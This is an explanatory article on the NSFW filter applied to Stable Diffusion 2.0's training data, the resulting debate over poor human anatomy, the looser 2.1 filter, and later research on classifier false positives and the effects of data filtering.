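# Stable Diffusion 2.0's filter on sexual images, the complaints about human anatomy, and the looser filter of version 2.1

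## What changed between versions 1, 2.0 and 2.1

Stable Diffusion is a family of image generators that produce pictures from a user's written description, called a prompt. The start-up Stability AI released the first version in August 2022 with the company Runway, the University of Munich and the research groups EleutherAI and LAION, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an all-around improved version*. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and run or alter it on their own computer.

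Stability AI released version 2.0 on 24 November 2022 and version 2.1 on 7 December, according to its release notes, *Stable Diffusion Version 2* (2022). Before training 2.0, the company used an automatic filter to remove nude and sexual images, known as NSFW ("not safe for work"), from its training data. Many users then found that 2.0 drew people and art styles worse than version 1 had, and Stability AI loosened the filter for 2.1.

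People still disagree about whether the filter caused the poor anatomy and whether it blocked the images it was meant to block. Stability AI changed several other things at the same time, so examining either question requires the record of how the models were trained.

### How the model learns from captioned images

Training starts from a picture and its caption. The training program adds random noise to the picture, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to hide it completely, and a neural network estimates the noise that was added. The program then adjusts the network's parameters to make its next estimate slightly better. Once trained, the network can make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing some of the estimated noise in each of about 50 rounds.

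Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the data sheet published with the model, describes the three components that do this work. An autoencoder first shrinks the picture to an eighth of its height and width, with four numbers for each point of the smaller grid. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes 786,432 numbers to store, and its compressed version, the latent, takes 16,384. Everything else happens on the latent, and the autoencoder then turns it back into a full picture.

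The text encoder only turns the caption into numbers. It was already trained, and Stability AI kept it fixed while training the rest of the model.

The drawing falls to the image network, a type of network called a U-Net, which has 865 million parameters in version 2. It receives the noisy latent along with the text encoder's numbers, which enter through a mechanism called cross-attention that lets each region of the picture respond to the words that concern it. If $z$ is the latent of a training picture and $\epsilon$ the random noise, the network sees the mixture

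$$z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much picture and how much noise go in at noise level $t$. With $c$ for the encoded caption, training makes the following error as small as it can:

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. The larger version 2 model, which makes pictures 768 pixels wide, estimates a weighted combination of noise and picture (the "v-objective") instead of the noise alone, but the principle is the same. Each step, or adjustment of the parameters, used a batch of 2,048 pictures.

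The U-Net learns human anatomy, such as how many fingers a hand has and which way an elbow bends, from its training pictures, so a filter that removes pictures of people leaves it fewer examples of anatomy to learn from. The text encoder learned its associations between words and images earlier, from other data. A bad result may therefore occur because the U-Net saw too few examples of the thing in the prompt, or because the numbers it receives from the encoder don't distinguish that thing from others.

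### LAION-5B and its classifier

The captioned pictures came from LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion web image links with captions. LAION is a German non-profit that receives money from Stability AI. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues describe in *LAION-5B* (2022) how they searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with an alt-text, the short description that a web page can give for a picture that fails to load. Many of these descriptions have little to do with the picture. To remove these mismatches, they used CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. They dropped every pair whose embeddings were too different, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion images.

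Schuhmann and colleagues tried to exclude illegal material but left legal pornography on the list, preferring to tag it and let each user of the data decide whether to include it. Every entry therefore has a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the image is NSFW. Stability AI's model cards call this score punsafe.

The score comes from a small classifier that uses the image's CLIP embedding, a list of 768 numbers, instead of its pixels, as NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter* explains in the manual for a tool that includes the classifier. In the code that NVIDIA documents, the embedding passes through four layers with 64, 512, 256 and 1 outputs. The network has roughly 214,000 parameters, about one for every 4,000 in the U-Net. Such a small network takes little compute to run over billions of images, but it can use only the features of a picture that the embedding preserves.

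To collect training examples, Schuhmann and colleagues searched an older LAION dataset for images close to keywords in five categories, "neutral", "drawing", "porn", "hentai" (sexual drawings in the Japanese style) and "sexy". Together with additions from two art collections, this gave them over 682,000 images, more than half of them neutral and about 38,000 "sexy". They also used these images for an earlier, larger classifier, for which they counted "sexy" as NSFW along with the two pornographic categories. So they were trying to detect more than pornography from the start, and how the classifier treats ordinary pictures of people matters a good deal for the anatomy question.

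### What a threshold does

Stability AI dropped images from training if their punsafe score was above a chosen threshold. It set the threshold at 0.1 for version 2.0 and 0.98 for most of the extra training behind version 2.1. A lower threshold excludes more images, so version 2.0 had the stricter filter.

The change of filter affects only images with scores between the two thresholds, 0.1 and 0.98. In an invented example, a photograph of a mountain lake scores 0.05, a holiday snapshot of a woman in a bikini scores 0.4, and a pornographic photograph scores 0.99. Both thresholds keep the lake and remove the pornographic photograph, but the snapshot is removed at 0.1 and kept at 0.98. If the snapshot is harmless, its removal at 0.1 is a false positive.

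Both settings are far from 0.5, the default in NVIDIA's tool. NVIDIA advises users to inspect a sample of scores before choosing a value. At 0.1, the filter removes an image even if the classifier puts the chance that it is NSFW at one in eight. At 0.98, it keeps an image with a score of 0.9, although the classifier rates that image as very probably NSFW. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the announcement of version 2.1, describes the new setting as less aggressive but still enough to strip out adult content. However, the new setting removes only images that the classifier is nearly certain are NSFW.

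The number of images that scored between 0.1 and 0.98 cannot be worked out from the width of that range, because scores may not be spread evenly over the scale. Schuhmann and colleagues report that the detector marked 3% of LAION-5B as NSFW, but that share depends on the cut-off. The model cards do not include the number of images Stability AI removed at either of its cut-offs.

### The training record

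According to *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, Stability AI took an "aesthetic" subset of LAION-5B for version 2.0 and then applied the NSFW filter. The filter's threshold was 0.1 throughout training, which the model card describes as "conservative". To enter the aesthetic subset, an image needed a rating of at least 4.5 from a second automatic scorer, which estimates how pleasing people would find a picture. The company trained the base model for 550,000 steps at 256 by 256 pixels, then for 850,000 steps at 512 by 512 on the images that were large enough. It then trained the base model for another 290,000 steps to make the 768-pixel model, using a subset of larger images for the last 140,000.

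Version 2.1 did not start over. Stability AI fine-tuned it, meaning that it took the finished 2.0 models and trained them further. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1 Model Card*, the 768-pixel model first had 55,000 more steps under the old threshold of 0.1 and only then 155,000 at 0.98. The 512-pixel model went straight to the looser filter for 220,000 steps, as Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, an adapted copy of Stability AI's card for that model, records. (The 2.1 cards still carry a paragraph on training data from version 2.0 that mentions only the threshold of 0.1. A reader who stops at that paragraph will come away with the wrong filter.)

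Adding up the steps behind each finished 2.1 model gives the following:

| Stage of training | Threshold | 512-pixel model | 768-pixel model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 base, at 256 pixels | 0.1 | 550,000 | 550,000 |
| 2.0 base, at 512 pixels | 0.1 | 850,000 | 850,000 |
| 2.0, continued for the 768-pixel model | 0.1 | none | 290,000 |
| 2.1, first part of fine-tuning | 0.1 | none | 55,000 |
| 2.1, fine-tuning with the looser filter | 0.98 | 220,000 | 155,000 |
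| Total | | 1,620,000 | 1,900,000 |
| Share of steps at 0.98 | | about 14% | about 8% |

Version 2.1 was therefore trained mostly under the strict filter, with a short period under the loose one at the end. Pictures that the first filter had excluded made up an even smaller share of its training than that period did, because a threshold of 0.98 also admits everything that had already passed at 0.1. If LAION's 3% is any guide, the pictures that had already passed were probably the large majority of those admitted under the loose filter.

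A share of 8% of the training steps does not prove that the looser filter had little effect. A step at 256 pixels handles a quarter as many pixels as a step at 512, so counting steps may give the early, coarse stage too much weight. Counting pixels instead raises the looser filter's share to about 18% for both models, assuming that the 768-pixel model trained at 512 pixels until its last 140,000 steps of version 2.0 and at 768 from then on. The absolute numbers are not small either. At 2,048 pictures a step, 155,000 steps cover about 317 million pictures and 220,000 steps about 451 million, counting repeats. The model cards also list a learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the parameters. Stability AI kept it constant after a brief warm-up, so late steps could still change the model a good deal.

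The fine-tuning also did not cover every 2.0 model. In November Stability AI had built two other models on the 2.0 base, one that fills in parts of a picture and one that follows the depth of a scene. The model card for the 512-pixel model lists no 2.1 version of either.

### What else changed

Version 1 had also learned from LAION-5B, through a large English subset, a high-resolution subset and an aesthetic one. It had no NSFW filter on its training images. The removal of nude images came with version 2, as The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reported, and Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, defended it chiefly by objecting to a public model that contains both NSFW content and images of children. In the same release the company replaced the text encoder. Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP for this job, and version 2 uses OpenCLIP, which LAION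 developed with Stability AI's support. (The NSFW classifier runs on embeddings from OpenAI's CLIP in any case. That is a separate use of the same model.)

| | Version 1.x | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | August 2022 | 24 November 2022 | 7 December 2022 |
| NSFW filter on training images | none | punsafe threshold 0.1 | threshold 0.98 for the last 155,000 or 220,000 steps |
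| Text encoder | OpenAI's CLIP | LAION's OpenCLIP | same as 2.0 |
| Starting point | own training | from scratch, nothing carried over from 1.x | fine-tuned from 2.0 |
| Extra steps on top of 2.0 | | | 210,000 (768 pixels) or 220,000 (512 pixels) |

Stability AI trained version 2.0 from scratch, so the model could learn about bodies only from the filtered set. Had the company fine-tuned it from version 1.5 instead, it would have started with everything 1.5 had learned about bodies from unfiltered pictures. The size of the image network doesn't explain the complaints about anatomy, because the U-Net has the same number of parameters in 1.5, 2.0 and 2.1.

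When the same prompt produces a worse figure in 2.0 than in 1.5, the difference therefore reflects the combined effect of a new filter, a new encoder and a new training run. The encoder alone could change the results considerably. Willison noted in *29th November 2022* (2022), a blog entry from the week of the release, that many old prompting tricks stopped working with OpenCLIP, the new encoder, including adding the illustrator Greg Rutkowski's name to get good fantasy art.

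Versions 2.0 and 2.1 allow a cleaner comparison because they share the same encoder and network design, but the filter was not the only change between them. Stability AI attributed the differences to "more data, training, and less restrictive dataset filtering", and the 768-pixel model was trained for those 55,000 additional steps on strictly filtered images before the looser filter was introduced. Separating the effect of the filter from that of the extra training would require a 2.0 model trained for the same number of additional steps, all with the strict filter's threshold of 0.1. Stability AI's release notes list no such model.

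## The case for the filter and the case against it

People argued about the filter in November 2022 without any such comparison. In a Reddit thread about the release, started by the user hardmaru, one commenter complained that the announcement read like one for ordinary software and asked for measurements instead, ideally from a test in which people judge pictures from 2.0 and 1.5 side by side. Both sides argued mostly from principle, individual pictures and the chat messages of Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI.

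### Mostaque's argument for a clean base

Mostaque explained the filter to users on Discord, a chat service. According to The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder and users are mad* (2022), he wrote that you "can't have kids & nsfw in an open model", so the company had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the nsfw".

His reasoning depends on image generators being able to combine things they learned separately. The Verge illustrated its article with a picture from version 2 in which a person in a spacesuit crouches by a puddle next to some ducks. The training data need not contain any such photograph, as long as it contains spacesuits, puddles and ducks. In the same way, a model trained on ordinary photographs of children and on legal pornography could produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) even if its training data contained none. Removing illegal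 images from the data, as LAION tried to do, would not prevent this, so one of the two legal kinds of image has to be removed as well.

The model's openness also matters. A company that runs its generator on its own servers can refuse prompts and check pictures before showing them, but Stability AI can't do this when the model runs on someone else's computer. A commenter on Alberto Romero's essay *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*, in The Algorithmic Bridge, wrote that Midjourney, a closed rival, can filter prompts, while Stability AI can only filter its training data, which does more harm to the pictures.

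Mostaque also argued that adding content to a model is much easier than removing it, The Decoder reported. On that view, the shared base should be clean, and people who want more should add it themselves. He compared the base to a pizza base on which everyone puts their own toppings, and told users on Discord that "A good model should be usable by everyone". A second-hand account gives the claim about removal some support. Another commenter on The Algorithmic Bridge, who followed Midjourney's weekly question sessions, wrote that the company had tried to clear pornography out of the training data for its version 4, and had retrained from scratch because it had found unwanted content very hard to suppress in a model that had already learned it.

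The two arguments are hard to reconcile, though. Version 2.0 can still depict children, so if sexual content is easy to add, anyone can recreate the combination that worried Mostaque. The filter could keep Stability AI from distributing a model with that ability and make the ability harder to obtain, but it could not stop a determined person from obtaining it.

### The users' case

Many users objected to Stability AI making this choice at all. One wrote on Reddit that the decision whether to make NSFW content "should be in the hands of the end user", and called the removal censorship and contrary to the philosophy of open source. On this view, an open model is a tool, and the person who uses it is responsible for the result. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community for NSFW image generation, made a similar argument for unrestricted models, saying, "An artist's brush is not blocked from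 drawing anything".

The comparison to a brush is imperfect, because a brush doesn't give its user the skill to make a convincing fake photograph of a real child. But the objection doesn't depend on that comparison. Users who make lawful nudes still lose something because of what other people might do. In his argument, Mostaque doesn't deny this loss but treats it as less important than the risk.

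Other users cared less about who decides than about the results. "They have nerfed the model," one complained, using gamers' slang for deliberately weakening something. Creative Bloq quotes a reply to Stability AI on Twitter that called the filter a "big mistake" because it "got triggered by every other classical painting", and accused the company of forcing "puritan values" on everyone. The reply may have been about version 1's safety checker, a separate program that inspects finished pictures, rather than the classifier that sorted the training data. Still, the example shows why the two sides could disagree about the filter's mistakes. Someone who only wants pornography removed would count a nude by Titian as a false positive, even though a filter that looks for nudity is right to flag it.

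Another user thought the new model could not match the old one, because "it can't create something it has never seen before". This is compatible with Mostaque's point about combination, since a generator can put familiar things together in new ways but does badly with things that were missing from its training. Mostaque relied on that limitation when he removed nudity. But sexual pictures also show ordinary anatomy, such as shoulders and knees, so the same gap in the training data might both protect children and spoil innocent pictures of people.

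The same user claimed that Stability AI had removed "the majority of the high-quality images", for which there is no evidence.

Complaints about anatomy are harder to date than those about nudity. Early reports by The Verge and Creative Bloq cover nudity, celebrities and artists but don't mention badly drawn bodies. Neither does Meyer's (2022) Fortune column of 30 November, *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*. Stable Diffusion had learned to draw hands, according to the caption of a picture credited to Mostaque in Romero's newsletter of 28 November.

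The complaint was established by 7 December, when Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, a news post by a company that makes machine learning software, described 2.0 as worse at people in general, "NSFW or otherwise", and said that many users were underwhelmed. The post appeared on the same day as Stability AI's own explanation and gives the same cause, so it is good evidence of the complaints but adds little independent evidence about why the figures were poor. Later that month Unstable Diffusion promised its backers a model that could "better handle human anatomy", according to CBR's *Kickstarter bans project involving AI generated art*, but that promise was also a sales pitch.

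Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024. It also produced mangled figures, and users again blamed the removal of adult images. Ars Technica's *Ridiculed Stable Diffusion 3 release excels at AI generated body horror* (2024) noted that version 2.0 had had similar problems depicting humans.

### Unstable Diffusion's answer

Mostaque complained that none of his critics could explain why anyone should publish a model with both children and sexual content in it. Unstable Diffusion accepted that a model should include only one of the two, and chose sexual content.

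In December 2022 the group started a crowdfunding campaign on Kickstarter to build its own model. According to Kotaku's *Kickstarter Suspends AI-Generated Image (Well, Porn) Project [Update]*, the group accused the last company to release open image models of giving in to its investors and releasing a "heavily neutered version" of its earlier model. In its ethics guidelines, the group promised to exclude all children from its training data to rule out abuse through its service. GAMINGbible's *AI generated porn project banned from Kickstarter* reported that, for $25,000, the group planned to train on 75 million images, split evenly among anime and cosplay, art from sites such as ArtStation and DeviantArt, and photographs.

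A model trained without pictures of children would meet Mostaque's condition as well as one trained without nudity, and it could learn from far more pictures of adult bodies. But it would be useless for a birthday card or a family scene, and finding the pictures of children among 75 million would require another automatic filter, which would make its own mistakes.

Another reason for doubt is that the group could probably afford only to train an existing model further with its $25,000. Stability AI used over a million hours of computing on A100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, to build version 2, according to O'Connor (2022) in *Stable Diffusion 1 vs 2*, a guide for developers. Spread over that many hours, $25,000 comes to two and a half cents an hour, far less than it costs to rent such a chip. If the group started from any version of Stable Diffusion, its model would already be able to depict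 children, and leaving them out of the new pictures would not remove that ability. Mostaque's remark about how hard content is to remove applies here too.

Backers had pledged $56,177 to Unstable Diffusion's campaign when Kickstarter suspended it and refunded them. In its statement, Kickstarter asked, among other things, whether a project copies artists' work and whether it puts anyone at risk of harm. Unstable Diffusion blamed the site's "capitulation to a loud subset of artists" and began collecting money through its own website.

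### The users who were not alarmed

Some users thought there was little to argue about. Stability AI had not withdrawn version 1, so anyone could still run it, and version 2.0 was also open, so the community could restore nudity by fine-tuning. "Do not freak out", one of them wrote on Reddit, adding that people would soon be able to make naked pictures of their favourite celebrity and that they already could. The user meant to reassure people annoyed by the filter, but the comment also suggests that the filter could do little to prevent such pictures.

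The cost of the fine-tuning that both Mostaque and these users relied on depends on what the model is missing. A hobbyist on the forum of fast.ai, an organisation that teaches machine learning, joked in the thread *Stable Diffusion v2* that the release had made about five hours of that day's fine-tuning of version 1.5 obsolete. O'Connor describes a technique called textual inversion, which teaches a model a new "word" from a handful of pictures. An amateur can do either. A handful of pictures can teach a model one character or style, but correcting a general weakness with bodies would take a much larger collection. A commenter on The Algorithmic Bridge argued that only companies could afford that, and named NovelAI, which charges a subscription for its fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion and keeps it closed. If the commenter was right, fine-tuning was much less useful to people who thought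 the base model itself was badly made than to people who wanted to add a single character or style.

Romero partly defended Stability AI. He granted that 2.0 was "objectively much more limited" than its predecessor at making art, and he found the users' anger reasonable in some respects. But he thought the law would eventually limit image generators and that the company was wise to adapt early. He pointed to the lawsuit then under way over Copilot, a programming assistant that Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI had trained on other people's code. A few days later, Romero (2022) wrote in *What You May Have Missed #10* that the new model "may not be so bad after all".

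Nearly all of this concerns artists. Romero mentions the removal of NSFW images but doesn't argue for it, so his essay supports the company's caution in general but doesn't affect Mostaque's argument about children.

### The separate complaint about artists

Users of version 1 had often asked for pictures in the style of Greg Rutkowski, who had objected publicly to the practice. When his name stopped working in prompts for 2.0, many users concluded that Stability AI had removed his pictures, and those of other artists, from the training data. This complaint arose at the same time as the one about nudity. Stability AI said openly that it had filtered out nudity, but it denied filtering out artists' work.

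Mostaque denied having restricted artists on purpose. "There has been no specific filtering of artists here," he told The Verge. He pointed to the new text encoder. OpenAI had trained the old one on "loads of celebrities and artists", he wrote, and LAION's data had fewer of them, so the new encoder had not learned to connect those names with a look. Romero contradicts this, writing without a source that the company kept the artists' pictures but deleted their names from the labels.

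Mostaque's explanation fits what is known about the models. Version 1's image network was also trained on LAION's pictures, and users could imitate Rutkowski's style through OpenAI's encoder. But part of the explanation is a guess, because OpenAI never published the encoder's training data. Mostaque said that "nobody knew what was in it", so he can only have inferred from how well the encoder handled artists' names that the data included many of them.

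Version 2.1 kept the encoder of 2.0, so comparing it with earlier versions partly tests whether the encoder caused the losses. O'Connor compared pictures from 1.5, 2.0 and 2.1 with identical settings and found that 2.1 still fell short of 1.5 on Rutkowski's style, as one would expect if the encoder was to blame. But 2.1 produced a recognisable Robert Downey Jr. where 2.0 had failed, and Stability AI described it as "much better" than 2.0 at various art styles. The encoder cannot explain those gains, so the filter or the amount of training must have contributed to the losses too. O'Connor's comparisons use only a few pictures each, and he calls them neither rigorous nor exhaustive.

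The Verge also asked Mostaque whether the company had made the changes to head off lawsuits, and he did not answer. Meyer calls a legal motive "a reasonable assumption", and Romero thinks it is the most likely one, because a company that wanted to protect artists would have done so from the start. Mostaque's silence proves little, since companies that expect to be sued normally keep quiet about legal strategy. A legal motive would also be compatible with the encoder explanation, because Stability AI could have chosen an encoder with public training data partly because it was safer to defend. Mostaque did say he wanted to let artists opt in or out of future versions.

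### What Stability AI conceded

On 7 December, about two weeks after releasing version 2.0, Stability AI conceded much of the users' complaint. In announcing version 2.1, the company said that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so that users "had to work harder to get similar results generating people". It said it had listened to its users and adjusted the filter to reduce false positives, and it promised "improved anatomy and hands".

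The company admitted that it had lost pictures of people from the dataset and that good figures took more effort, but it did not say that 2.0 was unable to draw them. It also credited the 2.0 dataset with better architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. For the remaining problems, it recommended negative prompts, which list what the model should avoid. It said that adding "too many fingers" to such a list "occasionally fixes" the problem.

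Stability AI loosened the filter's threshold in version 2.1 but kept the principle that adult content should stay out. Mostaque had presented the matter as a choice between children and NSFW content, but a threshold is a matter of degree. The company had to decide how much sexual material to let through to restore the quality of its pictures of people. The 2.1 announcement does not mention children or explain why the looser filter was still strict enough for the purpose Mostaque had given two weeks earlier.

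The two sides disagreed about whether the user or the developer of an open model should choose its content, which no measurement can settle. But each side also relied on a claim about what the filter did. Users argued that it had made 2.0 worse at drawing people, even in innocent pictures. If the encoder or the new training run was responsible instead, Stability AI weakened its protection for little gain when it loosened the filter in 2.1. Mostaque argued that removing sexual images from training would keep the model from producing them, including CSAM. But one person on the fast.ai forum who tried 2.0 shortly after its release found it "trivial to produce NSFW content".

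## Did the filter cause the poor anatomy?

The usual explanation is that LAION's classifier gave high scores to many harmless pictures of people, and the strict threshold of 0.1 removed those pictures from the training data. This left the U-Net, the part of the model that draws, with too few examples to learn how bodies fit together. When Stability AI released version 2.1, it conceded that the filter had removed pictures of people. Later research confirms that the classifier gives high scores to harmless pictures, but it is much less certain that the filter removed enough of them to cause the poor anatomy.

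### How often the classifier flags harmless people

*Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a study of hateful content in LAION's datasets, reports that LAION tested its classifier on 3,000 hand-labelled images and that it classified 96.1% of them correctly. A classifier with high average accuracy can still do badly on a particular kind of picture.

In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) looked for such weak spots in three classifiers: LAION's, the safety checker built into Stable Diffusion 1.5, and NSFW-CNN, which researchers had used to filter a different dataset. The test pictures showed people but nothing NSFW, so every flagged picture counts as a false positive. Of these, 11,106 came from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), a collection gathered automatically from the web, and 11,628 from MSCOCO, a standard set of photographs of everyday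 scenes. A control set contained 11,685 pictures without people.

LAION's classifier flagged a single control picture. It flagged 834 of the GCC pictures (7.5%) and 249 of the MSCOCO pictures (2.1%), and most of those showed women:

| Share of harmless pictures flagged | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
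| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. To find out what had raised the score, Leu and colleagues covered random parts of a picture and recorded how the score changed. The score depended mainly on faces, particularly women's. In one picture it depended on a woman's face even though the man beside her was showing much more skin.

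The audit used a threshold of 0.7 for LAION's classifier, while version 2.0's filter used 0.1, so the filter would have removed every picture the audit flagged and probably more. For pictures like those in GCC, version 2.0 therefore lost at least 18.5% of the harmless pictures of women. GCC is probably a better guide to LAION-5B than MSCOCO is, because GCC and LAION-5B both came from automatic searches of the web. However, some of the flagged pictures had a sexual tone, so not all are plain errors.

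### How many pictures went missing

In 2022 OpenAI described a similar problem with DALL·E 2, its image generator. It had filtered violent and sexual images out of several hundred million captioned pictures, using a threshold chosen to catch nearly all of them even though it would also remove many acceptable pictures. OpenAI reasoned, as Mostaque later did, that teaching a model something new is easier than making it forget. The filter removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures broke no rule. In the captions, "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. A filter can therefore remove a modest share of all pictures but a much larger share of the pictures of women.

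Stability AI's model cards give no such figures for either threshold, but outsiders have examined a sample of the data behind version 1. *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* describes a search engine that Willison built for 12,096,835 of the images and has since taken offline. The blogger Andy Baio used it and found only 222 images with the maximum punsafe score of 1. Even images that scored 0.9999 rarely showed nudity. Baio did not count the images above 0.1 or 0.98, and the sample contains only pictures with high aesthetic ratings, which may include less pornography than the rest. But if his observation about nudity holds more widely, even the looser filter of version 2.1 removed many harmless pictures.

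Other strict filters have removed only a small share of the data. *MONET* (2026), a newer collection of captioned images, mostly from the web, lost 2.1% of its pictures to safety filtering, even though a flag from any one of several classifiers was enough to remove a picture. Version 2.0 may have lost a larger share, given how LAION's classifier treats women. Even so, a lot of training data remained. The base model processed about 1.7 billion pictures at 512 pixels, counting repeats. If one in ten showed a person, about 170 million of them were pictures of people.

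So a general shortage of pictures of people seems unlikely. A shortage of certain kinds, such as women playing sports or people in swimwear, is more plausible, because those pictures show joints and limbs that clothes and portraits hide. OpenAI has some evidence on how much the kind of picture matters. Removing near-duplicates cut its training data by almost a quarter, yet human judges slightly preferred the resulting model to one trained on everything. But OpenAI also trained GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with and without the filter on sexual and violent images, and the filtered version produced almost exclusively men for the prompt "a ceo". OpenAI reported no ratings of picture quality for the two GLIDE models, which would have been more useful here.

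### Ratings of the different versions

Versions 1.5 and 2.0 differ in their text encoders as well as the filter, and version 2.1 had more training than 2.0 as well as a looser filter. According to the training histories in *EVALALIGN* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), version 1.5 had about 1.3 million training steps at 512 pixels, compared with 850,000 for the 2.0 base model. The fine-tuning for the 512-pixel version 2.1 later made up about half of that gap. Fingers take up few pixels, so the extra training at high resolution may have helped version 1.5 with hands.

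The other difference is the minimum aesthetic rating. For most of its training, version 1.5 used pictures rated above 5, while version 2.0 accepted anything from 4.5. Portraits of women are common among the highest-rated pictures, so the stricter cut-off may have given version 1.5 a larger share of pictures of people, regardless of the NSFW filter. Weights & Biases blamed the poor anatomy on both the filter and a wider focus on non-human subjects in version 2.0's training data.

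If the strict filter did broad damage, people should rate 2.0 below both 1.5 and 2.1. Two research groups have each rated all three versions the same way. Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, had at least five people judge how much each picture looked like a real photograph, and reported each model's win rate, the chance that it beats another picked at random from the 26 tested. Tan and colleagues measured "faithfulness" with five questions, about bodies, hands, faces, objects and common sense, using prompts that mostly describe people, animals and real objects.

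| Measure | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality, win rate | 88% | 72% | 84% | 76% |
| Faithfulness, test of 24 models | 1.36 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 1.55 |
| Faithfulness, test of 8 models | not tested | 1.38 | not tested | 1.18 |
| HPS v2, automatic score | 29.9 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 31.1 |

Version 2.0 beats 1.5 in both studies, and it beats 2.1 in one of them. HPS v2, a program trained to predict which pictures people prefer, also shows no dip at 2.0. (These HPS v2 scores come from prompts that test how well a picture matches its description.)

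These numbers are evidence against a general collapse in quality, but they are too noisy to show whether anatomy got worse. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 were both trained without an NSFW filter, yet their win rates differ more than those of 1.5 and 2.0. The order of 1.5 and 2.1 also reverses between the two faithfulness tests. Tan and colleagues publish only each model's average over the five questions, so a higher score on furniture could hide a lower score on hands. Raters also chose option 0 when a picture showed no hands. If those zeros entered the average, a model would score worse for producing pictures without hands. Lee and colleagues did not score anatomy separately.

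Users made similar complaints about Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024, which makes it more reasonable to suspect the filter in 2.0. Ars Technica reported that users blamed filtering, but it did not report any test of that explanation. Stability AI had also replaced the U-Net with a different kind of network by then, so the later model is weak evidence about what went wrong in 2.0.

### An experiment that changed only the data

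Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, came much closer to a fair test. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator seven times, for 100,000 steps each, changing only the training images. LlavaGuard, an automatic safety classifier, marked 96,000 of the 7.94 million images in their full collection (1.2%) as unsafe, a label that covers violence, weapons and several other categories as well as nudity and sex.

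Friedrich and colleagues trained one model on the full collection and another on the collection without its 96,000 unsafe images. For two more, they added copies of unsafe images until these made up 5% of the data for one and 9.6% for the other. They trained the last three on smaller sets of 1 million or 100,000 images.

They used three automatic measures of quality, on 30,000 pictures that each model made from MSCOCO captions. The first, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares a whole set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. A neural network turns every picture into a list of features, and the calculation uses the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of those features in the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$):

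$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. CLIPScore measures how close a picture's CLIP embedding is to that of its prompt. ImageReward, a model trained on people's preferences, estimates how much they would like a picture. Higher scores are better on the last two.

| Unsafe share of training images | FID | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Unsafe outputs | Unsafe outputs after fine-tuning |
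|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.1 | 0.261 | −1.226 | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 27.9 | 0.260 | −1.191 | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 28.0 | 0.261 | −1.189 | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 27.7 | 0.260 | −1.214 | 26.4% | 32.2% |

The filter had no measurable effect on quality, but it made the model safer. The unsafe outputs in the table come from 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which are meant to elicit something unsafe. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe pictures. Retraining with five random seeds gave an average of 17.7% unsafe outputs for the filtered data and 21.8% for the full collection, so the difference is not due to one unusual run.

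Much of the benefit disappeared after Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that four safety classifiers all labelled safe. As the last column shows, the rate for the cleanest model rose by 8.7 percentage points. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning made the models more capable and realistic in general, which also makes unsafe pictures easier to recognise.

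The experiment also tested whether the share of unsafe images mattered separately from their number. When all 96,000 were in a training set of 1 million, 26.2% of the model's pictures were unsafe, compared with 20.6% when the same images were in a set of 7.94 million. The effect of a larger share levelled off quickly, and about half of it was already present at a share of 1.2%. Nobody has measured such a curve for anatomy, but if it is similar, a model trained on data full of people would lose little accuracy when a filter removes some of them. It would lose more on rare poses, which start from a small share.

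The results do not refute the claim by users of Stable Diffusion 2.0 that its filter caused the poor anatomy. Friedrich and colleagues removed only 1.2% of the images, and about two fifths of those, or half a percent of the collection, contained nudity or sexual content. Version 2.0's filter may have removed far more images, many of them harmless. The image generators FLUX and Midjourney made nearly all the training pictures in *No Safe Dose*. A model trained on these pictures learns to draw bodies as those generators do, so filtering photographs from the web could have a different effect.

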